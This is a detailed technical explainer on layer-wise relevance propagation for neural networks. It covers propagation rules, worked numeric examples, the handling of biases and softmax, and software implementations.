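# Layer-wise relevance propagation: how it assigns relevance to pixels and time steps, and why the result differs from sample to sample

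## What layer-wise relevance propagation is asked to do

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a trained neural network. It takes a number the network has computed, such as the score for the class "boat" in a photograph, and divides it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of the photograph or the time steps of a recorded signal. Each part's share is its relevance. Relevance can be positive or negative, and the shares add up to the score, apart from small losses. Plotting the shares in colour over the photograph produces a heatmap, or relevance map.

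*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers, both neural networks and older models that collect statistics of small local patterns. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a summary page from Fraunhofer HHI, one of the Berlin institutes that developed the method, lists later versions for recurrent networks, one-class support vector machines and k-means clustering. LRP needs no retraining, but it does need access to the network's weights and intermediate values, unlike methods that only feed a model altered inputs and record its outputs.

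### Neurons, class scores and softmax

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. The first layer holds the input values. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. For neuron j, with incoming values aᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and bias bⱼ:

zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ  and  aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ)

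The function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. Its output aⱼ is the neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron has weights 1 and −2 and bias 0.5, inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 1.5 and an activation of 1.5, while inputs of 3 and 2 give a sum of −0.5 and an activation of 0. Convolutional layers, the standard building block for images, work the same way, since a convolution is also a weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases on example data. After training they stay fixed, and only the input changes from one prediction to the next.

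The last layer of a classifier outputs one score per class. A softmax usually then turns these scores into probabilities by computing exp(s) for each score s and dividing by the total over all classes. LRP normally starts from the score before the softmax. In *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) explain the value of the "boat" neuron just before the softmax layer, and Bach and colleagues also left the softmax out when they explained handwritten digits. The choice matters because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. With two classes at scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. If the second score falls to 0, the probability of the first rises to 0.88 although its own score has not changed. An explanation of the probability would therefore mix evidence for one class with the lack of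 evidence for the others. In regression there is no softmax, and the number to explain is the predicted quantity.

### Contribution and sensitivity

LRP is meant to answer a question that *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) words as "how much did the input feature contribute to the prediction". This contribution is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which is how the output would change if the feature changed. Sensitivity is usually measured by the derivative of the output with respect to the input.

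In a linear model f = Σ wᵢxᵢ, sensitivity and contribution are clearly distinct. If xᵢ rises by one unit, f changes by wᵢ, so the sensitivity is the weight. The contribution of xᵢ to f is the product wᵢxᵢ. The table shows this for f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ and two samples.

| Input | Sensitivity (weight) | Value in sample A | Contribution in A | Value in sample B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
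| x₁ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| x₂ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| Sum | | | f = 7 | | f = 1 |

Both samples have the same sensitivities but different contributions, which add up to the prediction for each sample. In sample A, the input with the largest weight contributes nothing because its value is zero. Samek, Arras and colleagues conclude from this case, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, that an explanation should reflect how the data and the model interact, so no input feature is relevant or irrelevant in itself.

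Many sensitivity maps show the squared derivative, which also discards the sign. Montavon and colleagues point out that these squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, so such a map breaks down how steep the function is at that point rather than its value. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares the two kinds of map for an image of a scooter. The empty street had high sensitivity, plausibly because motorbike-like shapes painted there would raise the scooter score. LRP assigned the relevance to the scooter-like structures that were actually in the picture.

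Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how much the two answers can differ. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three coupled equations whose solution circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing region, the variables x and y are close to zero, and a small change in either can send the trajectory into the other lobe, so sensitivity to them peaks there. Input × gradient multiplies each sensitivity by the value of the input, so it gives x and y low scores in the same region because their values are so small. LRP in its plainer forms behaves much like input × gradient in a network of this kind. Over 500 states, the signed scores of the sensitivity methods had a correlation of between −0.08 and 0.02 with those of LRP's group. Without the signs, the correlation reached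 at most 0.35. Higgs and colleagues also computed the corresponding quantities directly from the Lorenz equations, without a network, and these fell into the same separate groups. The gap is therefore due to the difference between the questions, not to the network, though the exact figures come from a system with only three inputs.

Neither answer is better in general. Someone who wants to know what to change in an input needs sensitivity, which is how the output responds to a disturbance of the inputs. LRP instead divides the output among the inputs, as Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) describe in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*.

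A contribution of the form wᵢxᵢ also depends on what zero represents. If a white pixel has the value 0, it contributes nothing to any weighted sum in the first layer, however much its whiteness matters for the class. In one of their digit experiments, Bach and colleagues rescaled the images so that white became −1 and black became 1, which allowed both to contribute evidence. Standardising data subtracts each variable's mean, so zero becomes the average and a plain LRP map accounts for departures from average conditions. Readers therefore need to know how the inputs were scaled to interpret a relevance map.

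### A definition by constraints

Bach and colleagues did not define LRP as an algorithm. They set out conditions, and any procedure that meets them counts as LRP. The chief condition is conservation, which requires the same total relevance in every layer from the output down to the input:

f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾

Here R⁽ˡ⁾ is the relevance of a neuron in layer l, and layer 1 is the input. A stricter version describes the process as messages that travel backwards along the connections. Each neuron divides all its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and its own relevance is the sum of the portions it receives from above. The conditions don't specify how large each portion should be, but it is usually proportional to what the lower neuron supplied during the prediction.

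Conservation alone is a weak demand, and the 2015 paper contains a counterexample to prove it. Suppose that the model is a single layer,

f(x) = b + Σ α_d φ_d(x_d)

where each of V inputs passes through a function φ_d of its own and then receives a weight α_d. One could define relevance as

R_d = f(x) · |α_d φ_d(x_d)| / Σ |α_d φ_d(x_d)|

that is, divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up to f(x) exactly. But every share now has the same sign as f(x). Applied to sample B above, the formula gives x₁ a relevance of 0.55, x₂ a relevance of 0 and x₃ a relevance of 0.45. The total is 1, as it should be, and yet x₃, which took 5 away from the output, appears as support for it. In an image with a negative score for "boat", every pixel with any relevance would speak against a boat, including the pixels of a hull. Bach and colleagues call such a reading unrealistic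 for many classification problems and propose instead

R_d = b/V + α_d φ_d(x_d)

which spreads the bias evenly and otherwise leaves each term as it stands. For sample B, with no bias, this gives 6, 0 and −5. The total is again 1, so conservation cannot tell the two decompositions apart.

Conservation alone is not enough to choose a decomposition. Bach and colleagues also state in words that positive relevance must mean evidence for the class and negative relevance evidence against it. They suggest an ordering as well. If a neuron has positive relevance and a positive total input, a lower-layer neuron that supplied a larger positive amount should not receive a smaller share than one that supplied a smaller positive amount. These criteria rule out some decompositions but do not determine a single one. The ordering compares only positive amounts, and the absolute-value formula satisfies it for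 sample B. Samek, Montavon and colleagues also hold that a good decomposition needs criteria beyond conservation, and they conclude that no single propagation rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

Different rules give different maps. In the Lorenz-63 test, input × gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with two LRP rules and 0.68 with a third, which passes on only positive contributions. Describing a heatmap only as "the LRP explanation" is therefore incomplete, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that users report the rule and its parameters along with the map.

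Recent theory describes this freedom more systematically. Gibaru and Nyiri derive several of the established rules from one optimisation problem. Each rule is the conserving flow of relevance that best matches a chosen reference, which describes how activation moved forward through the network. For the plain proportional rule, the reference is the signed contributions; other rules weight positive and negative contributions differently. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) has the related aim of naming the quantity that existing propagation methods compute. Such work makes it clearer what a user commits to by picking a rule, but the user must still choose among references instead of decompositions. When Gibaru and Nyiri applied the rules to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the resulting maps differed in their signs, in the share of the output left to the biases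 and in how well they matched the network's response to changes in the image.

### What a positive or negative value means

The sign of relevance refers to the output being explained. A pixel with positive relevance for "boat" raised the boat score in this image, and a pixel with negative relevance lowered it. In a regression task, the sign shows whether an input pushed the predicted value up or down. Inputs with large negative relevance therefore still matter, while inputs with relevance near zero played little part.

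LRP can start from any class score, so one image has as many relevance maps as there are classes. Bach and colleagues show this with a handwritten "4" whose top is open. In the map for class "4", the blank area at the top has strong positive relevance. In the map for class "9", the same pixels have negative relevance, since a "9" would have a stroke there to close the loop. Similarly, in an image of a "3", the missing strokes on the left side count for "3" and against "8", while the middle horizontal stroke counts for both. Maps for classes the network did not choose are useful when it misclassifies an image, because the user can look for what supported the correct label and what outweighed it.

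The digit examples also show that a good map need not outline the object, though many people expect it to. The blank pixels above the "4" are evidence even though they are not part of the digit. For this reason, Bach and colleagues chose not to score their maps by how well the relevance stayed inside the shape. Context can also serve as evidence in photographs. Their aeroplane classifier, for example, seemed to use blue sky.

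### One prediction and the whole network

LRP produces what Higgs and colleagues call a local explanation, which covers an individual prediction. They contrast this with a global explanation, which describes the general patterns and key features behind a model's predictions across a dataset. LRP is local by construction because it takes one input and one output value and divides that value among the parts of the input. Montavon and colleagues likewise define an explanation as the features that contributed to a decision "for a given example".

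One direct way to get a global description is to search for an input that makes a class score as high as possible and treat the result as the network's prototype of the class. A weakness of this method, as Montavon and colleagues note, is that a class with several typical appearances may have no single prototype that represents it.

People who compute relevance maps nonetheless often have a global question in mind. An influential LRP study makes this clear in its title, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' body language, and the name now refers to models that reach correct answers through an accident of the data. Samek, Arras and colleagues mention a competition-winning classifier that recognised images of horses by a copyright tag. A heatmap with relevance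 on the tag shows that the tag raised the horse score in that one photograph. The global question is whether the classifier depends on the tag for horses in general and would fail without it.

The Lorenz-63 study had only three inputs, so Higgs and colleagues could move from local to global explanations by plotting the scores for thousands of states at once and seeing where in the system each variable mattered. This is harder with images, which have tens of thousands of pixels, because the same pixel can show a horse's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. To get a global explanation, users have to average the maps, sort them into groups or translate them into something that recurs from image to image. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) describes an extension of this kind that condenses a model's behaviour over a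 dataset into a set of prototypes. Each of these steps adds assumptions that are not part of LRP.

Even with a linear model, a relevance map for a single sample can mislead. A user who saw only sample A would conclude that x₁ plays no part in the model, while a user who saw only sample B would conclude that x₁ is the main support for the output and x₂ has no effect. Yet both maps are exact and come from the same model. With a linear model, the user can check the weights to see what each input does. A deep network has no equivalent set of fixed weights from input to output, because the slope that links a pixel to the output can change from one sample to the next.

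## Computing a relevance map by hand

LRP works through a deep network one layer at a time, because each neuron starts from a weighted sum, which is as easy to divide as the output of a linear model. The procedure has six steps:

1. Feed the sample through the network and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Choose the target output, the single number to explain.
3. Give the target neuron its starting relevance, usually its own value, and give every other output neuron zero.
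4. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, using a propagation rule.
5. At each lower neuron, add up the portions arriving from above to get that neuron's relevance. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next layer down, as far as the input.
6. Add up the relevance of all input elements and compare the total with the starting relevance.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, compares the conservation of relevance in this procedure to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits.

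### The LRP-0 rule

The simplest propagation rule is LRP-0, which Bach and colleagues derived from what each neuron supplies during the prediction:

R(i←k) = (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ

Here k is a neuron with relevance Rₖ, i is one of the neurons that feed it, and R(i←k) is the portion of Rₖ, or message, that goes from k down to i. The numerator is i's contribution to k's weighted sum, and the denominator is the whole sum over all neurons h that feed k. A neuron that supplied 30% of the sum therefore receives 30% of k's relevance. Step 5 then gives Rᵢ = Σₖ R(i←k).

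The proof of conservation takes two lines. For a single neuron k, the numerators of its messages add up to the denominator, so the fractions add up to 1:

Σᵢ R(i←k) = Rₖ · (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) / (Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) = Rₖ

For the whole layer, summing all messages by sender or by receiver gives the same total:

Σₖ Rₖ = Σₖ Σᵢ R(i←k) = Σᵢ Σₖ R(i←k) = Σᵢ Rᵢ

Repeating the argument for every layer carries the starting relevance down to the input unchanged.

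The fractions need not lie between 0 and 1. If a neuron's contribution has the opposite sign to the sum, its fraction is negative and its message has the opposite sign to Rₖ. The other fractions then add up to more than 1. The rule is also undefined when the denominator is zero, as Bach and colleagues acknowledge. An inactive ReLU neuron is not a problem, because its activation is zero, so it receives no relevance from the layer above and has none to pass on. Programs still add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and LRP-ε is a separate rule based on adding such a constant.

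### A worked example

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

For the sample (3, 2), the forward pass gives h₁ = 6 − 2 = 4, h₂ = −3 + 4 = 1 and y = 5, which is the starting relevance. Since h₁ contributed 4 to y and h₂ contributed 1, their relevances are 4 and 1.

In the next layer down, x₁ contributes 6 to the weighted sum of h₁ and x₂ contributes −2, so the messages from h₁ are (6/4) · 4 = 6 and (−2/4) · 4 = −2. For h₂, x₁ contributes −3 and x₂ contributes 4, so the messages are (−3/1) · 1 = −3 and (4/1) · 1 = 4.

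| | Message from h₁ | Message from h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| x₂ | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Each column adds up to the relevance of a hidden neuron, and each row adds up to the relevance of an input. The relevance map is (3, 2), and its total of 5 matches the output.

The finished map contains less information than the table. The relevance of x₁ is 6 units of support through h₁ minus 3 units of opposition through h₂, but the map shows only the result, 3. The absolute values of the messages add up to 15, three times the total of the map. In a large network, a pixel with relevance near zero may therefore have had no effect, or strong effects that cancelled out.

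### What a bias absorbs

Suppose that h₁ has a bias of +1, so that h₁ = 5 and y = 6. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* follows the usual convention of treating the bias as the weight from an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. The bias is therefore included in the denominator and receives a share of the relevance. The 5 units of relevance at h₁ split into 6 for x₁, −2 for x₂ and 1 for the bias. The bias has no neurons below it, so its unit goes no further. The inputs again get (3, 2), which adds up to 5 although the output is 6.

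With a bias of −1, the output is 4, but the inputs still receive a total relevance of 5. Their total relevance can therefore be higher or lower than the score.

A user who wants the input relevance to match the output exactly has to hand the bias to the inputs. One option is to divide it evenly, as Bach and colleagues did for a single linear layer. Another is to leave it out of the denominator, which enlarges every message from h₁ by the factor 5/4. For the bias of +1, the results are:

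| Treatment of the bias | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias keeps its share | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Share divided evenly | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Bias left out of the denominator | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

The last version has the right total, but it lowers the relevance of x₂ because of the bias, a constant unrelated to x₂. Assigning a share of the relevance to the bias itself avoids such side effects, but the relevances of the inputs then don't add up to the right total, and the difference has to be explained.

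This affects how to read the check in step 6. Captum's *LRP*, a documentation page for a PyTorch attribution library, calls the difference between the summed relevance and the model output the convergence delta. It says the delta should be zero and attributes other values to rules with a stabilising term. Biases can also cause a gap, as the example shows. A stricter test is to record the shares of the biases and stabilising terms and add them to the input relevance. The total should equal the starting relevance up to rounding error, and any remaining gap points to a mistake in the code.

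### Choosing what to explain

*AudioMNIST* (2018), which applies LRP to audio classifiers, leaves the starting relevance to the user. This choice changes what every number in the map means. The example network can illustrate this with y as the score of class A and a second output, h₁ − h₂, as the score of class B. For the sample (3, 2), the scores are 5 and 3, so the network predicts A.

To explain class B, the user starts with 3 at the output for B and zero at the output for A. The hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ then have relevance 4 and −1. The messages from h₁ are 6 and −2 as before. Those from h₂ change sign and become 3 and −4, because h₂ lowered the score of B, so an input that reduced h₂ counts as support for B. The map for B is (9, −6). The table compares it with the maps from four other starting points.

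| Quantity explained | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Score of A, starting from 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Score of B | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| Score of A minus score of B | −6 | 8 | 2 |
| Probability of A (input × gradient) | −0.63 | 0.84 | 0.21 |

#### Predicted class or true class

Most users explain the class with the highest score, or the correct class if the prediction is wrong, as Samek and colleagues suggest. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which explains document classifiers, starts LRP from a vector with the chosen class's score and zeros elsewhere, so that each class is explained separately.

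*Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016) gives a short program for handwritten digits that also applies a ReLU to the class scores. This leaves positive scores unchanged but sets negative scores to zero, which makes the maps for those classes blank. To find out what counted against the correct label when its score is negative, the user has to remove the last ReLU.

#### One score or a difference

x₁ contributed 3 to the score of A and 9 to the score of B, so it narrowed A's lead, although the map for A alone suggests that it was the main reason for predicting A. The difference map gives x₁ a relevance of −6. For LRP-0, a user can obtain the difference map by subtracting the map for B from the map for A, since every message is proportional to the relevance of the neuron that sends it.

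*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) criticises the usual start for this reason. Considering only the target class can assign relevance to the wrong regions of an image, so the paper proposes a start that also takes the other classes into account. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes the related method DeepLIFT, instead normalises the contributions across classes, because adding the same amount to every class score does not change the softmax output. In the example, subtracting the average of the two maps from the map for class A leaves (−3, 4), which is half the difference map.

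The distinction matters most when classes resemble each other. In Montavon's photograph of a castle, VGG-16 gives "castle" a score of 11.0 and "church" a score of 9.5. A user who asks what looked like a castle can use a map for "castle", which divides all 11 units among the pixels and may highlight walls and towers that support both classes. To see why the network did not answer "church", the user can map the difference between the scores, which divides only 1.5 units.

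#### Score or probability

The softmax turns scores of 5 and 3 into a probability of 0.88 for A. Starting from 0.88 at the output for A, without going through the softmax, only rescales the map for A to (0.53, 0.35). Tracing the probability back through the softmax gives something else. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), which uses relevance maps in training a tumour classifier, states the gradient for two classes with scores z₁ and z₂ and probability p₁:

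∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂)

The bracket is the gradient of the score difference, so multiplying by the input gives the difference map times p₁(1 − p₁), which is 0.105 in the example. If the scores were 10 apart, this factor would be about 0.00005 and the map would be almost zero, even though the predicted class would have a higher probability. This is the paper's reason for starting before the softmax.

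Probabilities also make samples hard to compare. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* illustrates this with a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax, applied to x₁ + x₂. Inputs of 50 and 0 raise the probability from 0.5 to nearly 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. Inputs of 100 and 100 raise the probability by the same amount, but the two inputs now split the increase, so x₁ gets 0.25, half as much as before, even though its contribution to the score has doubled.

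A user should also check where the model object ends. The classifier in Captum's own code example returns class probabilities.

#### Starting from the score or from 1

Starting the backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the output score turns relevance into shares of the score. This makes it easy to compare how the score is divided in different samples, but it hides how large the scores were. A sample with a score of 0.5 produces colours as strong as one with a score of 50.

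When the score is negative, starting from 1 also reverses the signs. For example, a class C with the score −h₁ + h₂ gets −3 for the same sample. Starting from −3 gives (−9, 6), so x₁ lowered the score and x₂ raised it. Starting from 1 gives (3, −2), which suggests the opposite. According to its documentation, Captum divides relevance by the output score so that the values add up to 1. Users must multiply the values by the score to compare them with the results of other programs, which also restores the signs.

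### Convolution, pooling and batch normalisation

LRP-0 applies to a convolutional layer unchanged, because each output of the layer is a weighted sum over a small window of the input. The windows overlap, so the relevance of an input element adds up the messages from every window that contains it. For example, with the input (1, 3, 2) and a filter with weights 1 and 2, the two windows give 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 4 = 7. If both outputs have relevance 7, the first passes 1 and 6 to the elements in its window, and the second passes 3 and 4. The relevance of the input is then (1, 9, 4), and the middle element has the most partly because it lies in both windows.

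A max-pooling layer shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* and Samek and colleagues give all the relevance to the neuron with the largest value. Montavon instead treats the layer as average pooling during the backward pass, which makes it an ordinary linear layer. For a block with values 4, 1, 0 and 3 and a relevance of 4, the first method gives (4, 0, 0, 0) and the second gives (2, 0.5, 0, 1.5). The first method follows what the network computed, while the second produces a smoother map because it also assigns relevance to values the network discarded, such as the 3, which was close to the maximum. Both conserve relevance, so step 6 cannot be used to determine which one a program used.

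Batch normalisation rescales the weighted sums inside a network to keep training stable. After training it subtracts a fixed mean μ from each sum z, divides by a fixed standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned factor g and adds a learned shift t. These are all linear operations, so a program can merge them into the preceding layer by replacing its weights and bias:

w′ = g · w / σ  and  b′ = g · (b − μ) / σ + t

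Suppose h₁ has batch normalisation with μ = 2, σ = 2, g = 1 and t = 0 before its ReLU. For the sample (3, 2), the sum of 4 becomes (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The merged neuron has weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of −1, and also gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. If its relevance is 1, LRP-0 sends 3 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the bias. A program that passed the relevance straight through the normalisation would send 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂, so two networks that always give the same output would have different maps.

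In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde (2023) identifies this as a failure of implementation invariance, the requirement that an explanation should not depend on how a function is implemented. The remedy is canonization, which rewrites the network to suit the propagation rules without changing its function. Samek and colleagues merge the layers after training and before applying LRP, which works only if each normalisation layer is next to a linear layer. In DenseNet, an image classifier whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, several normalisation layers connect to several linear ones, so the standard merge does not apply.

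### LRP as a modified backward pass

Computing every message separately would be slow in a network with millions of connections. Montavon's tutorial, which accompanies a 2019 overview of LRP by the same research group, avoids this with four steps for each layer. In the case of LRP-0 they are:

1. zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ, with any bias included
2. sₖ = Rₖ / zₖ
3. cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖsₖ
4. Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ

In the lower layer of the example network, step 1 gives z = (4, 1). Dividing the relevance (4, 1) by these values gives s = (1, 1). Step 3 gives c₁ = 2 − 1 = 1 and c₂ = −1 + 2 = 1. Multiplying these by the inputs gives the input relevances (3, 2) without a table of messages. Other rules change the weights or add a term to zₖ but keep the four steps.

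Steps 2 and 4 are simple divisions and multiplications. Step 1 is a forward pass through one layer, and step 3 is the gradient of Σₖ zₖsₖ with respect to the activations, with sₖ held constant. Deep learning libraries provide both operations for convolutions and other layers, so the user does not have to write out the weights.

The connection with gradients goes further. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* writes the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. For LRP-0, the factors in neighbouring layers are related by

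cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · cₖ

In a ReLU network, the ratio aₖ/zₖ is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, the same as the derivative of the ReLU. The equation is then the chain rule, and LRP-0 gives the same map as input × gradient. In the example, both hidden neurons are on near (3, 2) and y = x₁ + x₂, so the gradient is (1, 1) and its product with the input is (3, 2), which matches the LRP-0 map. A user who wants only LRP-0 can call the library's gradient function and multiply the result by the input.

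For other rules, the backward pass has to differ from the true gradient while the prediction stays the same. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) gives a short recipe using forward hooks, which are functions that a library runs whenever data passes through a layer. The hook computes the sum z with the weights that the rule prescribes and replaces the layer's output with z · (output / z), where the library treats the quotient as a constant. The value is still the original output, but the gradient now flows through z. A single backward pass through the network, multiplied by the input, then gives the LRP map. Unusual architectures take more work. NFNet, an image classifier that does not use ReLU, required seven kinds of hook in the same paper.

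*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how much code this approach can save. An earlier implementation by the same project handled each layer explicitly and was about 4,000 lines long. The new one stores the ReLU outputs during the forward pass, uses the library's gradient engine for the rest, and is about ten times shorter. It supports only LRP-ε, and only in networks whose hidden layers use ReLU.

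The calculation is also fast. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* measured 204 LRP maps per second for VGG-16 on a graphics processor. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several altered inputs, produced 5.8 maps per second, and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, produced 2.4. An LRP map took roughly three times as long as a prediction.

Current libraries implement these techniques. Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP, has three main components, described in its *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*. Rules use hooks to overwrite the gradient of individual layers, composites assign a rule to each layer, and canonizers temporarily rewrite the model, for instance by merging batch normalisation. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents Zennit together with two tools for studying explanations across a dataset.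 For transformers, LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* describes replacement functions that leave the forward pass unchanged and compute relevance in the backward pass. With such a library, the user doesn't have to program the propagation but still has to choose a rule for each layer.

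## Choosing a propagation rule for each layer

LRP-0 conserves the total relevance exactly and has no parameters to set, but few users apply it throughout a deep network. One problem is that its denominator can be close to zero. For the sample (3, 5.9), the neuron h₁ in the example network receives 6 from x₁ and −5.9 from x₂, so its sum is only 0.1, about 1% of the output of 8.9. LRP-0 multiplies this small relevance by fractions of 60 and −59 and sends messages of 6 and −5.9. The other neuron, h₂, sends −3 to x₁. The relevance of x₁ is therefore 6 − 3 = 3, which is positive only because of h₁, a neuron that is barely active. If the layer above used a different rule, h₁ might have a larger relevance, and a relevance of 1 would produce messages of 60 and −59.

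The other problem is that LRP-0 maps get noisier as networks get deeper. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same map as input × gradient, and the gradient of a deep network is noisy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* shows this by running VGG-16 on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The score for "barbell" changed slowly from frame to frame, while its gradient changed much faster. In the worst case, the number of jumps in the gradient grows exponentially with the number of layers. Researchers call this effect gradient shattering.

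### LRP-ε

LRP-ε adds a constant to the denominator:

R(i←k) = aᵢwᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ,  where zₖ = Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

The positive constant ε is added to the denominator with the sign of zₖ, so it always moves the denominator away from zero. Each neuron passes on the fraction |zₖ| / (|zₖ| + ε) of its relevance, and ε absorbs the rest. All messages from one neuron shrink by the same factor, so negative contributions keep their sign and their size relative to the positive ones.

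For the sample (3, 2) and ε = 1, h₁ has a sum of 4 and passes on four fifths of its relevance, so its messages of 6 and −2 become 4.8 and −1.6. The sum of h₂ is 1, so it passes on only half, and its messages of −3 and 4 become −1.5 and 2. The resulting map is (3.3, 0.4), with a total of 3.7, which is 1.3 less than the output. The proportions also differ from those of the LRP-0 map (3, 2). x₂ loses most of its relevance because its positive relevance came through h₂, the weaker neuron. x₁ gains a little because its negative relevance also came through h₂ and was halved.

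For the sample (3, 5.9), the same ε reduces h₁'s messages from 6 and −5.9 to 0.55 and −0.54. The effect of ε depends on its size relative to the sums in the layer. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) left LRP-ε out of its results table because the scores were identical to those of LRP-0. To reduce noise, ε has to be large enough to absorb a noticeable part of the total relevance.

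### LRP-γ and LRP-αβ

LRP-γ enlarges the positive weights before dividing the relevance:

R(i←k) = aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕₖ + γwₕₖ⁺) · Rₖ,  where w⁺ = max(0, w)

With γ = 1, positive weights count double. For the sample (3, 2), the contributions to h₁ become 12 and −2, so its messages are 4.8 and −0.8. The contributions to h₂ become −3 and 8, so its messages are −0.6 and 1.6. The map is (4.2, 0.8). Negative evidence remains but is weaker, and the total is still 5.

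The enlarged denominator also shrinks the messages from neurons that are barely active. For the sample (3, 5.9), the denominator of h₁ rises from 0.1 to 6.1, and its messages shrink to about 0.20 and −0.10. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes this as smoothing the gradient. In the backward pass of LRP-0, a neuron's factor jumps from 0 to 1 when the neuron switches on. Under LRP-γ, the factor is the original sum divided by the enlarged one, so it rises gradually from zero. It is 0.02 for h₁ at (3, 5.9) and 0.4 at (3, 2).

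LRP-αβ divides positive and negative contributions separately:

R(i←k) = (α · (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / Σₕ (aₕwₕₖ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ / Σₕ (aₕwₕₖ)⁻) · Rₖ

The superscripts ⁺ and ⁻ mean that only positive or only negative contributions count. With α = 1 and β = 0, also called the z⁺ rule, negative contributions receive no relevance. All the relevance of h₁ goes to x₁ and all the relevance of h₂ goes to x₂, which gives the map (4, 1). As γ grows, LRP-γ approaches the same result. Under the z⁺ rule, an input that only lowered the score has zero relevance, so it looks the same in the map as an input that had no effect.

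With α = 2 and β = 1, the rule includes negative contributions but gives positive ones twice the weight. The messages to x₁ and x₂ are 8 and −4 from h₁, and −1 and 2 from h₂, which add up to the map (7, −2). x₂ now appears as evidence against the output, although LRP-0 counted it as support.

The condition α − β = 1 keeps the total relevance constant only if a neuron has contributions of both signs. The output neuron in the example has two contributions, 4 and 1, both positive. With α = 2 and β = 1 it would send back 8 and 2, twice its own relevance, so LRP-0 is a better choice there. If α − β differs from 1, the total changes by a constant factor in each layer, as *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* points out. Notation can also cause errors, because Kohlbrenner and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so their β is −1 where this formula has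 1.

### Rules for the pixel layer

Hidden-layer values are zero or positive after a ReLU, but pixels can be negative once images have been standardised. A pixel with the value 0 also receives no relevance under any of the rules above. The first layer therefore often has its own rule.

- The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, wᵢₖ² / Σₕ wₕₖ², and ignores the pixel values.
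- The flat rule gives every input of a neuron the same share.
- The zᴮ rule is for inputs with a known range, from a lowest value l to a highest value u. It replaces each contribution xᵢwᵢₖ with (xᵢ − l)wᵢₖ if the weight is positive and (xᵢ − u)wᵢₖ if it is negative. In other words, it measures the contribution from the least favourable value the pixel could have had.

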